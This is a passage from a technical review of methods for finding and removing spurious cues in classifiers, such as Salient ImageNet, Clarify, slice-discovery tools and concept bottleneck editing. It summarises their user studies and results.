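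The form of the advice can also affect whether people follow a biased system. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice, but when a biased system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the situation, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions without needing to detect the system's bias.

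## Judging a list of features the model uses

In the wolf and railway studies, people had to notice the cue themselves in a highlighted patch or a row of similar pictures. Software can instead pick out the features that contribute most to a class and show them one at a time. A person then only has to say whether each feature belongs to the category, without guessing a cue beforehand.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, justify dividing the work this way by noting that nobody can look through a million training images to anticipate which patterns a model will associate with each class. Judging features one at a time might also help with the problem from the railway studies, where participants ignored a repeated background. A background shown on its own has no relevant features next to it that could make it seem relevant too.

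### Five features for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tried this on ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1,300 training photographs for each of 1,000 classes. They used a robust network, which is trained to resist small changes to an image that are designed to mislead it. Earlier work had found that single neurons near the output of such a network often respond to something a person can recognise, such as flowers or water.

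The layer they examined has 2,048 neurons, too many for people to inspect for every class. They therefore ranked the neurons by how much each one contributes to the class score on average:

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the neuron to that class. A neuron with an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the score. Singla and Feizi kept the top five neurons for each class, whether or not the network's answers were right. An earlier method looked for neurons associated with errors, so it would miss a cue that leads to correct answers. The practitioners in Balayn's study had the same limitation.

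Crowd workers then judged each neuron. One panel showed the five photographs that activated it most, with maps of the pixels responsible, and altered copies that activated it even more strongly. The altered copies help when a map covers two things. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Another panel described the class with a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence.

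Five workers did each task. If most of them chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious. There were 1,160 tasks across 232 classes, and workers judged 160 features (about 14%) spurious. These came from 93 classes, or 40% of those examined. For the class "band aid", for example, fingers were a spurious feature.

The rate for the 232 classes turned out to be typical, even though models did especially well or especially badly on those classes. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the judging to all 1,000 classes, and workers called 630 of 5,000 features (12.6%) spurious. Those features were spread over 357 classes. The majority rule hides disagreement, because a vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one.

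A worker's verdict doesn't establish that other models rely on the feature. To check this, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured how far the accuracy of an ordinary network fell. The network correctly classified 95.4% of clean images of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any feature the workers had judged spurious, such as water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise over a core feature, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise over some spurious feature caused a drop at least 20% larger than noise over some core feature did.

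Singla and Feizi warn that their display may not work for cues without a location in the image, such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues partly address this by showing the photographs that activate a neuron least alongside those that activate it most. They tested this on classifying hair as blond or brown in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For some neurons, the maps marked faces instead of hair, which alone could suggest any facial feature. But the people in the most activating photographs appeared to be of a different race from those in the least activating ones. Researchers normally use CelebA to study gender as a spurious cue, and Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to find this racial bias. Users still have to work out how the two sets of photographs differ, which is closer to noticing a cue than to judging a named one.

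All these lists describe a robust network, but the engineer wants to know about a different classifier. For ImageNet, there is fairly good evidence that a list made from one network also applies to other classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared 89 models and found that their biases were highly correlated across classes, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method. They also showed that a new dataset doesn't require a new robust network. They kept the ImageNet neurons fixed, trained only a final layer on Waterbirds, and found neurons that responded entirely to the background. The engineer could do the same with her X-rays if she had the training set, though neurons trained on everyday photographs may represent X-rays poorly.

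### Cues that trigger the label alone

A classifier can give some weight to a bird feeder and still need to detect a bird before it predicts "hummingbird". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the class when the object is absent, and their method looks for such features.

Instead of single neurons, they use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most among the training images of one class. They show that the score for class $k$ splits into a sum of contributions from these components plus a constant:

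$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

The term $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is what component $l$ adds for image $x$. The components help with cues that appear in only some of a class's images. For example, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and one component picks out that group. The five neurons with the highest average contribution can miss the group because they can all respond to much the same images.

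For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software starts from a plain grey image and changes it to strengthen the component. It then keeps the ten components whose generated images the classifier most confidently assigns to the class. If a generated image shows a feeder without a bird, and the classifier is confident that the image shows a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

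A machine learning researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something outside the class, the five top training photographs consistently contained it, and the attribution maps fell mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person checked only the marked components, this step could not recover cues that the researcher had missed.

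Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, mostly among nine million images from another collection. They kept only photographs that four different classifiers all mislabelled, such as feeders labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus labelled "koala". Because of this selection, the examples show that the failure happens but not how often. Three of the four classifiers had ordinary training, so these cues were not peculiar to the robust network.

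The Spurious ImageNet benchmark contains 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. A model's score is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a real member of the class than to a photograph with only the cue. A model that ignores the cues should score 1. Among the listed models trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, scores ranged from 0.630 for the robust network to 0.882. Most models trained on much larger collections scored around 0.9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust network because it was one of the four classifiers used to select the photographs, and each photograph had to fool at least two of the four.

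### Lists that need no labels for the cue

The ImageNet lists mix relevant features with spurious ones, and a person has to check every one. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) try to put the likely spurious cues at the top. They start with a trained classifier and test images labeled by class but not by cue. They cut the images into patches and break down the network's activations into a small number of concepts, ten per class for Waterbirds.

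The ranking relies on the classifier's mistakes. A waterbird that the classifier takes for a landbird still has webbed feet and a bill, so what the picture lacks is more likely to be the water. The method computes a step in the activations that would help correct the mistake and records which concepts the step switches on or off. The score of concept $k$ for a class is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{FN} + E_{FP}\right)$$

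where $E_{FN}$ is the net share of missed members of the class for which the step switches the concept on, and $E_{FP}$ is the net share of wrongly included images for which it switches the concept off. If the correction adds "water" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the landbirds labelled as waterbirds, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

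Vitry and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with planted cues, Waterbirds and a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the digit, and it recovered both cues. On CelebA, where the classifier detects blond hair and the known cue is gender, it succeeded only partly. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the baseline concepts, and none exceeded 0.4. A person still has to judge the flagged concepts, because the score doesn't guarantee that they are spurious. For digit classifiers trained without the colour cue, the paper reports only that no concept scored above 0.7, so there could still have been false alarms above 0.55.

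People cannot take in an attribution map of sound at a glance, so in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) turn explanations into words. They mask short segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's answer, then keep the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains in 30 recordings per class. A language model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions into five recurring concepts, and a concept stays on the list if it appears for at least three of the six models.

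The researchers created spurious cues by training classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with a companion sound. They tested each classifier on recordings of the target with and without the companion. Each recall figure below is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other sounds.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Companion's name on the list |
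|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male Speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous Sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The dog classifier didn't learn to rely on the clock, so its list correctly omits the clock. The other four classifiers learned their cues, and the lists clearly name three of those four cues. When the researchers trained classifiers on recordings without the companions, no companion appeared on the lists. These results measure whether a cue appears on the list, but a listener would still have to reject it.

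Both methods score concepts one at a time, which can mislead when any one of several concepts is enough to produce the classifier's answer. Suppose it labels a picture "ship" if it detects either a hull or a harbour. If a picture has both, removing either one doesn't change the label, so neither seems necessary. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the answer when they erase every other concept from the network's internal representation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer.

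Canizales and colleagues do this for many images and count how often each set occurs. For some correctly labelled ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, and for some deer "forest" was. A user can see at once that neither is part of the object. They test their method on ordinary collections of object and satellite images, and assess how short the explanations are and whether they apply to new images. These tests don't measure what share of planted cues the method recovers, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

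### Cues that never reach the person

Even a person with good judgement can't identify a spurious cue that the list omits. The Salient ImageNet lists omit bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas, although Neuhaus and colleagues found that a network of the kind used to make those lists depends on all three. The lists also stop at five features. Longer lists would probably contain more spurious cues, because Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from one to five, and more of them at ranks four and five.

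Methods that name concepts from a fixed vocabulary can't identify concepts outside it. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers of tissue slides with 989 terms taken from captions of pathology images. They wanted to find out which tissue features define a disease, and compared the results with a pathologist's curated descriptions. After they added the terms missing from the vocabulary, the explanations recovered an average of 8 percentage points more of the described features. For one liver cancer, the share recovered rose from 48% to 81%.

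The vocabulary has a more serious gap for someone looking for spurious cues. The researchers used a language model to filter out terms that don't describe tissue, which makes sense for medical discovery but would leave no term for a pen mark on the slide or a quirk of the scanner. If a classifier relied on such a cue, the explanation could only describe it with tissue terms that happen to resemble it, and a pathologist might approve those terms.

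Some rankings also depend on a cue being unreliable. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) sort training images into clusters and measure how much each concept's link with a class varies between them. "Bed" may be strongly linked with cats in indoor pictures but not in outdoor ones, which makes it suspect. The shape of a cat is informative everywhere. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in the training data came with a bed, the data could not show which of the two was the cat. Vitry's ranking relies on the classifier's mistakes, and a cue that always agrees with the label in the test images may cause none.

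The hospital tag in Adebayo's hand X-rays was this kind of cue. A person could still reject it, however reliable it was, if the list ranked features by contribution rather than instability.

### Unclear names and crowded lists

A cue can also appear on the list under a name that the user can't judge. "Continuous Sound" might mean wind, traffic or a humming microphone, so Bolaños and colleagues recommend going back to the recordings to check whether it belongs to birdsong. They also found names that were wrong. Some of the audio-language models labelled applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched cries as sneezing. "Beep" appeared for applause because half of the recordings had labels related to music, and music that cuts off abruptly can sound like a beep. A user who dismissed "Beep" as an error might overlook a real link between applause and music in the data.

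Pictures avoid the need to name a feature, but they can also be ambiguous. Singla and colleagues asked workers whether the maps for a neuron highlighted the same visual feature across a larger set of images. Workers said yes for 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones. Spurious items on a list are therefore more likely to combine several visual features, which makes a single judgment about each item less reliable.

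Lazard and colleagues examined how false entries can obscure the right one. They chose 200 tissue concepts and collected images with and without each. A vision-language model trained on pathology then scored every image against the whole vocabulary. The best-matching term separated the two sets of images with a reasonable average AUC of 0.731, but an average of 83.0 terms for each concept reached at least 0.65. The high-scoring terms for "clear cytoplasm" included "clear nucleus", which describes a different part of the cell.

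They then simulated how this affects an explanation. They generated artificial slides from two classes, with 20 patches per slide and scores for 989 concepts on each patch. One concept truly separated the classes. A chosen number of false ones also separated them, with an average AUC of 0.7, and the rest were noise. After training a classifier on these scores, they recorded the true concept's rank and averaged its reciprocal over 100 repetitions. This average is 1 if the true concept always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

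When the true concept had an AUC of 0.75 and there were at least 15 false ones, the average was 0.3 or lower, so in most runs the true concept did not come first. Real scores can be worse, since concepts with an AUC of 0.75 often had more than 50 false ones alongside them. The simulation concerns a concept that really defines the class, but false concepts would presumably outrank a spurious cue just as easily. A person who judged only the first few items might never reach the cue, and might mark features that the classifier doesn't use.

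Lazard and colleagues reduce the crowding by describing each image with a combination of about 25 terms, so that near-synonyms no longer all score highly. The average number of terms that reached an AUC of 0.65 fell from 83.0 to 1.9, but the right term also became harder to detect, with its average AUC falling to 0.582. Explanations of tumour classifiers still improved. Those built on the original scores had an F1 of 0.11 against the curated descriptions, about the same as explanations built from random terms (0.09), while those built on the combinations reached about 0.5.

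### When context is legitimate evidence

Even if the list is complete and every item has a clear name, the person still needs a rule for deciding which features are spurious. Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that merely tends to appear with it. Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on the class. Flowers are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", and one neuron that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "marmot".

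This rule is easy for crowd workers to apply, but it can label useful evidence as spurious. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match whose flame is so bright that the matchstick is barely visible. The flame is good evidence of a matchstick even though it isn't part of one. Workers also judged all five features spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Photographs of a space bar nearly always include other keys, and it is debatable whether a classifier that uses them has made a mistake.

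Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that people use context too, which is one reason they call a cue "harmful" only if it is enough on its own to produce the label. Under their test, a classifier may use a feeder to become more confident about a blurry hummingbird, but it should not predict "hummingbird" when there is none in the image. Mistakes on empty feeders are partly due to the available labels, since the standard version of ImageNet has no class for bird feeders and a classifier that must pick one of its 1,000 labels has no correct option. The failure is clearer in photographs of bees on a feeder, because "bee" is one of the labels and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird".

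Whether context helps depends on where people will use the classifier. Suppose it has to tell ibex from domestic goats, and mountains appear in 90% of the ibex photographs and 30% of the goat photographs. A mountain then multiplies the odds of an ibex by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and its absence multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. If hikers take the new photographs and the percentages hold, a classifier that ignored mountains would make more mistakes. In a zoo, neither animal has a mountain behind it, so the background doesn't help tell them apart, and a classifier that still divides the odds by seven will miss many of the ibex.

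Under the formal definition in the first section, the mountain would be spurious in the zoo but not for the hikers. A crowd worker who only knows what an ibex looks like cannot make that distinction. Wang and colleagues leave the decision to the person who will use the model. That person sees which cues the model relies on and chooses the ones its performance should not depend on.

The rule for ImageNet would exclude a chest drain because it isn't part of a collapsed lung. That is right in an emergency department, where the classifier has to find patients whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. But a researcher searching an archive for past cases of collapsed lung might reasonably keep the drain as evidence. The researcher and an emergency doctor could agree entirely about what a collapsed lung looks like and still disagree about whether to count the drain.

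## Describing a cue from the model's mistakes

Lee and colleagues designed Clarify so that a user can compare the pictures a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong and describe the difference in words, instead of judging features that software has listed.

### From a phrase to a retrained classifier

Clarify shows held-out images from one class at a time, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. In the earlier example of a classifier that tells squares from ovals by colour, the user notices that the misclassified squares are red and types "red" to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it".

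CLIP then scores how well each held-out square matches the word. Clarify finds the cut-off that best separates the mistakes from the correct answers and turns the result into an error score:

$$\text{error score} = 2\,(A - 0.5)$$

$A$ is the average of the share of mistakes that score above the cut-off and the share of correct answers that score below it. If 36 of 40 mistakes score above the cut-off for "red" and 128 of 160 correct answers score below it, the shares are 90% and 80%, so $A$ is 0.85 and the error score is 0.70. The error score is 0 for a phrase unrelated to the mistakes and 1 for a phrase that perfectly separates them from the correct answers.

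A low score can mean that the user is wrong about the pattern or that CLIP matched the phrase to the wrong squares. Clarify shows which squares matched the phrase, so a user who finds blue squares among the matches for "red" can try "crimson" instead.

The phrase also divides the training images of that class. $D_{>}$ contains the squares that match "red" more closely than the cut-off, and $D_{\leq}$ contains the rest. Retraining minimises the larger of the two average losses (the loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce):

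$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\leq})\big)$$

Suppose the training set has 900 blue squares with an average loss of 0.1 and 100 red squares with an average loss of 2.0. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average loss, 0.29, which weights every square equally. Under the new rule, only the red squares count until their average loss falls to that of the blue ones. One word therefore changes the weights of all 1,000 images without anyone labelling them by colour, but the training set must include some red squares.

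### What 26 people wrote

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers online, all with some programming experience. They did not need to know anything about machine learning. After a short tutorial, each participant described the errors of one classifier trained on Waterbirds and one trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

The paper lists every phrase but doesn't count how many were useful. It identifies each participant's best phrase, the one that led to the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. For Waterbirds, 19 of these 26 phrases, such as "forest", "greenery" and "no water", refer to the scenery. The other seven include "beak", "seagulls" and "red". So at least 19 participants described the planted cue in some form.

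The known cue in CelebA is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Only four of the 26 phrases that produced the best classifiers mention men, and three more mention women. Others include "curly hair", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". Participants noticed the men more often than this suggests, since "men" is by far the most common entry among the phrases with the best error scores. So for many participants, the phrase that best described the errors was not the one that produced the best classifier.

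The table compares classifiers that all use the same CLIP network and retrain only its final layer.

| Training method | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Standard, with equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Group labels for every training image | 81.3% | 89.2% |

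Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy, but the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with standard training, the average participant raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA. Equal class weights alone raise CelebA worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%, so much of the gain there doesn't require a description. On Waterbirds, however, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

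The results for CelebA are also weak evidence that people named the cue. Most of the best phrases don't mention gender, yet worst-group accuracy varied little between participants, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Some phrases could stand in for gender, since short hair is more common among men, but it is harder to see how "white backgrounds" could. Retraining with randomly chosen phrases would have shown how much of the gain came from the training rule rather than from what people wrote. The averages also use each participant's best phrase, which a user without group labels couldn't identify.

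Participants also found that the CelebA classifiers consistently missed people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. Lee and colleagues count these as previously unknown spurious correlations, but dark blond hair may be a borderline case of "blond". A phrase that fits the errors can point to a spurious cue, an unusual type of genuine example or a vague category, and the error score is the same in each case.

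### Thirty-one hard subgroups in ImageNet

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, after software had narrowed the 1,000 classes to 100 and suggested ten keywords for each. The software skipped classes with very high accuracy because they have too few mistakes to compare, so this search would miss cues that nearly always lead to the right answer.

They found 31 subgroups on which a standard model did badly. The model recognised sliding doors in buildings, for example, but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining modestly raised average accuracy on the hard subgroups, from 21.1% to 28.7%, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%.

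Each class has only 50 validation images, so a phrase could match a few mistakes by chance. But on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of photographs, the model again did worse on the described subgroup in 25 of the 31 classes. Not all of the descriptions are spurious cues. A rocky hillside is background for a bighorn sheep, but "tea cup" for the class "cup" and "shaggy dog" for the briard, a shaggy breed, describe the object itself.

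Lee and colleagues also tried Bias-to-Text, an automatic method that takes keywords from captions of the misclassified images. Its top keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for the bighorn. The subgroups it picked were easier for the model, with an average accuracy of 45.2%, and retraining on them lowered this slightly to 44.3%.

### Groups of errors that mislead people

With Clarify, users must find the pattern among the mistakes themselves. Slice discovery tools help by sorting a model's errors into groups, called slices, that seem to have something in common. A person then describes each slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether those descriptions are right.

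The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices, and the researchers made 20 more by picking the model's mistakes at random. Each participant saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each slice came from. For each slice, they looked at 20 images, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that fit. Three participants described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

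To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other photographs that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparable sample of the whole class. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
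|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fit the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct hypotheses was Domino's advantage over random mistakes. PlaneSpot's slices seemed just as coherent as Domino's, and participants found slices from both tools easier to describe than random mistakes, but about half of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong. Across the two tools, the number of images that fit a description was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these tools.

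A coherent slice can mislead because the tools look for mistakes. Suppose a model detects 85% of airplanes, both overall and at dusk. Among 200 photographs of airplanes at dusk, it misses 30. A tool that puts 20 of those misses on one screen gives the user a coherent slice and an obvious hypothesis, even though the model detects airplanes equally well at dusk. Clarify's error score guards against this error. Dusk photographs would make up the same share of the correct answers as of the mistakes, so "dusk" would score 0. Some of Johnson's participants asked for this kind of check, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was.

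People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Radiologists might agree more often about X-rays, since they share a vocabulary, but the study didn't include specialists.

A user who correctly hypothesizes where a model fails still has to work out why before they can name a cue. For example, a model might miss broccoli on pizza because it relies on dinner plates, or because the pieces are small and covered in cheese.

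### Searching for confident mistakes

An engineer with thousands of new, unlabelled images can't see which of the model's answers are wrong. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) developed a way to look for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, which they call unknown unknowns. In their example, the training set contains black dogs and white or brown cats. A classifier can separate the dogs from the cats by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog "cat".

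Low confidence can't reveal such mistakes, and checking every confident answer would take too long. The method first divides the confidently labelled images into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then asks a human "oracle" for the true label of one image at a time. An image $x$ that the model assigned to class $c$ earns

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

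where $o(x)$ is the oracle's label, the first term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how much the cost of asking matters. After sampling each group once, the method favours groups that have produced many mistakes, but gives a bonus to groups it has hardly explored.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with a classifier trained only on black dogs and cats that weren't black. They allowed labels for 20% of the images that the model had confidently classified as cats. The search soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly left the white cats alone. It came closer to the best possible search than random sampling did, and it did better than picking the least confident answers or the images least like the training set.

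The person's task here is much easier than in Clarify. She only has to say whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, so knowing the category is enough, and a radiologist could do the same for knees. The search groups the mistakes, but someone still has to look at the chihuahuas and brown dogs and realise that the model relies on colour. The experiments appear to have used the datasets' own labels as the oracle, so they don't show how often people would notice such a cue.

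*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to toxic-comment classifiers. An annotator confirms whether selected errors belong to the same slice, such as comments about one demographic group. For several slices, the best search strategies reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels for slice membership. People had already defined these slices, so finding an unfamiliar one could take more work.

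### Looking beyond the held-out images

AdaVision, the system introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), lets people search for a model's errors in a much larger collection of about five billion web pictures. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures. She marks which ones the model gets wrong, and the next round brings more pictures like those. A language model, GPT-3, suggests new descriptions to try.

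The 40 participants had all taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. They tested image classifiers, object detectors and captioning systems in rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full system as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve people found at least two separate faults with the full system, compared with one using the plain search. Some of the faults involved spurious cues. For example, one strong classifier predicted "microwave" for a kitchen countertop and "cauldron" for a witch's hat.

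Gao and colleagues then compared descriptions from AdaVision with Domino's automatic captions for six ImageNet classes. They retrieved new pictures for each description and counted how often the model failed on them.

| Source of the description | Strong model (ViT-H/14) | Weaker model (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Just the class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two ways of writing captions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
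| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The table leaves out captions that made no sense or didn't mention the class, which were 62% of the total for one version of Domino and 33% for the other. The people could try a description on new pictures and revise it, whereas Domino had only the ImageNet validation images. That ability to revise may explain much of the difference. In Johnson's study, people wrote the descriptions but couldn't test them, and many were wrong.

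Automatic descriptions can still mislead. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Domino attributes errors on pictures of women to "man", and Bias-to-Text attributes them to "native". Konforti and colleagues instead group a concept bottleneck model's errors by which concepts it got wrong. On Waterbirds, their classifier was right about roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone can't explain the failures. In one group of errors, the model also misclassified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. A user who typed "water" would have found only part of the problem. But the method can name the background only because the researchers included it among the concepts, so it wouldn't find a hospital tag that nobody had listed.

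### When the mistakes don't contain the cue

All of these methods need pictures in which the cue and the class disagree. Waterbirds on land are rare in the Waterbirds training set, but the validation set has 133 of them and 133 waterbirds on water, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust to changes in the mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues split the validation images evenly to measure accuracy on the rare groups. The even split also makes patterns in the errors easier to find, and Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training data to remove this advantage. CelebA is closer to an ordinary dataset. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in both its training and validation sets, but the dataset is so large that the validation set still has 182 of them.

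The engineer with the knee X-rays may have far fewer counterexamples. Suppose she looks at 200 held-out X-rays of arthritic knees, and the classifier recognises arthritis in 95% of those with the hospital tag and 40% of those without it. The last column gives the error score for a phrase that perfectly picks out the X-rays without the tag.

| Held-out X-rays | Mistakes with the tag | Mistakes without the tag | Accuracy | Error score |
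|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the tag, 100 without | 5 | 60 | 67.5% | 0.63 |
| 180 with the tag, 20 without | 9 | 12 | 89.5% | 0.53 |
| 200 with the tag | 10 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

In the first case, 60 of the 65 mistakes lack the tag, and a careful user has a good chance of noticing. In the second, 12 mistakes lack the tag and nine have it. This pattern is much harder to notice, though the score would confirm it if she thought of the phrase. In the third, every X-ray on both sides of the screen carries the tag. She may well find something that the ten mistakes share, perhaps that they look dark or slightly rotated, and her description could be correct but would have nothing to do with the tag. X-rays of healthy knees could still expose the cue if some of them carried the tag, but if none do, the held-out set contains no evidence of the problem.

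*GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding error slices in tasks such as object detection, acknowledges the same limit and suggests combining automatic search with human reasoning and specialist knowledge. Searching the web, as AdaVision does, can supply missing counterexamples for microwaves and witches, but Gao and colleagues warn that their image collection may not suit biomedical images. *UNBOX* (2026) does not need held-out mistakes. It generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, and a vision-language model describes them. When these descriptions guided retraining on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 88.6%. A generated image of a knee with a tag might expose the cue, if the software could draw the tag and describe it.

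The engineer could also collect X-rays from a hospital whose images weren't in the training set, which she could do without suspecting the tag. But if none of the new X-rays have the tag, it can't distinguish the ones the model gets wrong from the ones it gets right, so she would have to compare the new X-rays with the old ones. The two hospitals probably also differ in their scanners, exposure settings and patients, and any of those differences could seem to explain the errors just as well as the tag.

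## Removing the concepts that users mark as spurious

Once a user has identified a spurious cue, the most direct correction is to delete it from the classifier. A concept bottleneck model has a weight for each named concept, so a user can delete "hospital tag" by setting its weight to zero. An ordinary network has no part labelled this way. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested whether people could choose the right weights without knowing what was wrong with the training data.

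### Thirty people edit a classifier

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds the bottleneck to a network that has already finished training. Each concept $i$ has a vector $c_i$, and its score measures how far the network's activations $f(x)$ for an image extend in that direction:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

A linear layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The user study used CLIP as the network, so a phrase was enough to produce a concept vector. The phrases came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

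The researchers set up nine tasks with five classes each and planted a cue in one class per task. For example, all the training photographs of keyboards also showed a cat, but none of the test photographs did. The 30 volunteers were machine learning practitioners and researchers. For each task, they saw the name of the affected class and the ten concepts with the highest positive weights for it. The instructions asked them to remove concepts that might stop the model from working in the real world, and suggested that concepts unrelated to the class might be good ones to remove. Nobody told them what the cue was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks.

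The table shows average accuracy on the affected class. Greedy deletion repeatedly removes the concept, out of the ten, whose removal helps most on the test images. Fine-tuning retrains the model on images of the same kind as the test images. Both use information that the volunteers didn't have. The last column is for a version with a residual, an extra linear layer that goes straight from the activations to the label and recovers accuracy that the concepts lose.

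| Edit | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletion | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Deletion by users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy deletion | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Users deleted 3.65 concepts per task on average, in about 34 seconds. This raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, roughly half the gain from fine-tuning and over 80% of the gain from greedy deletion. Randomly deleting the same number of concepts slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the users' choices. Averaged over the nine tasks, all 30 users improved the model, but only eight improved it in every task.

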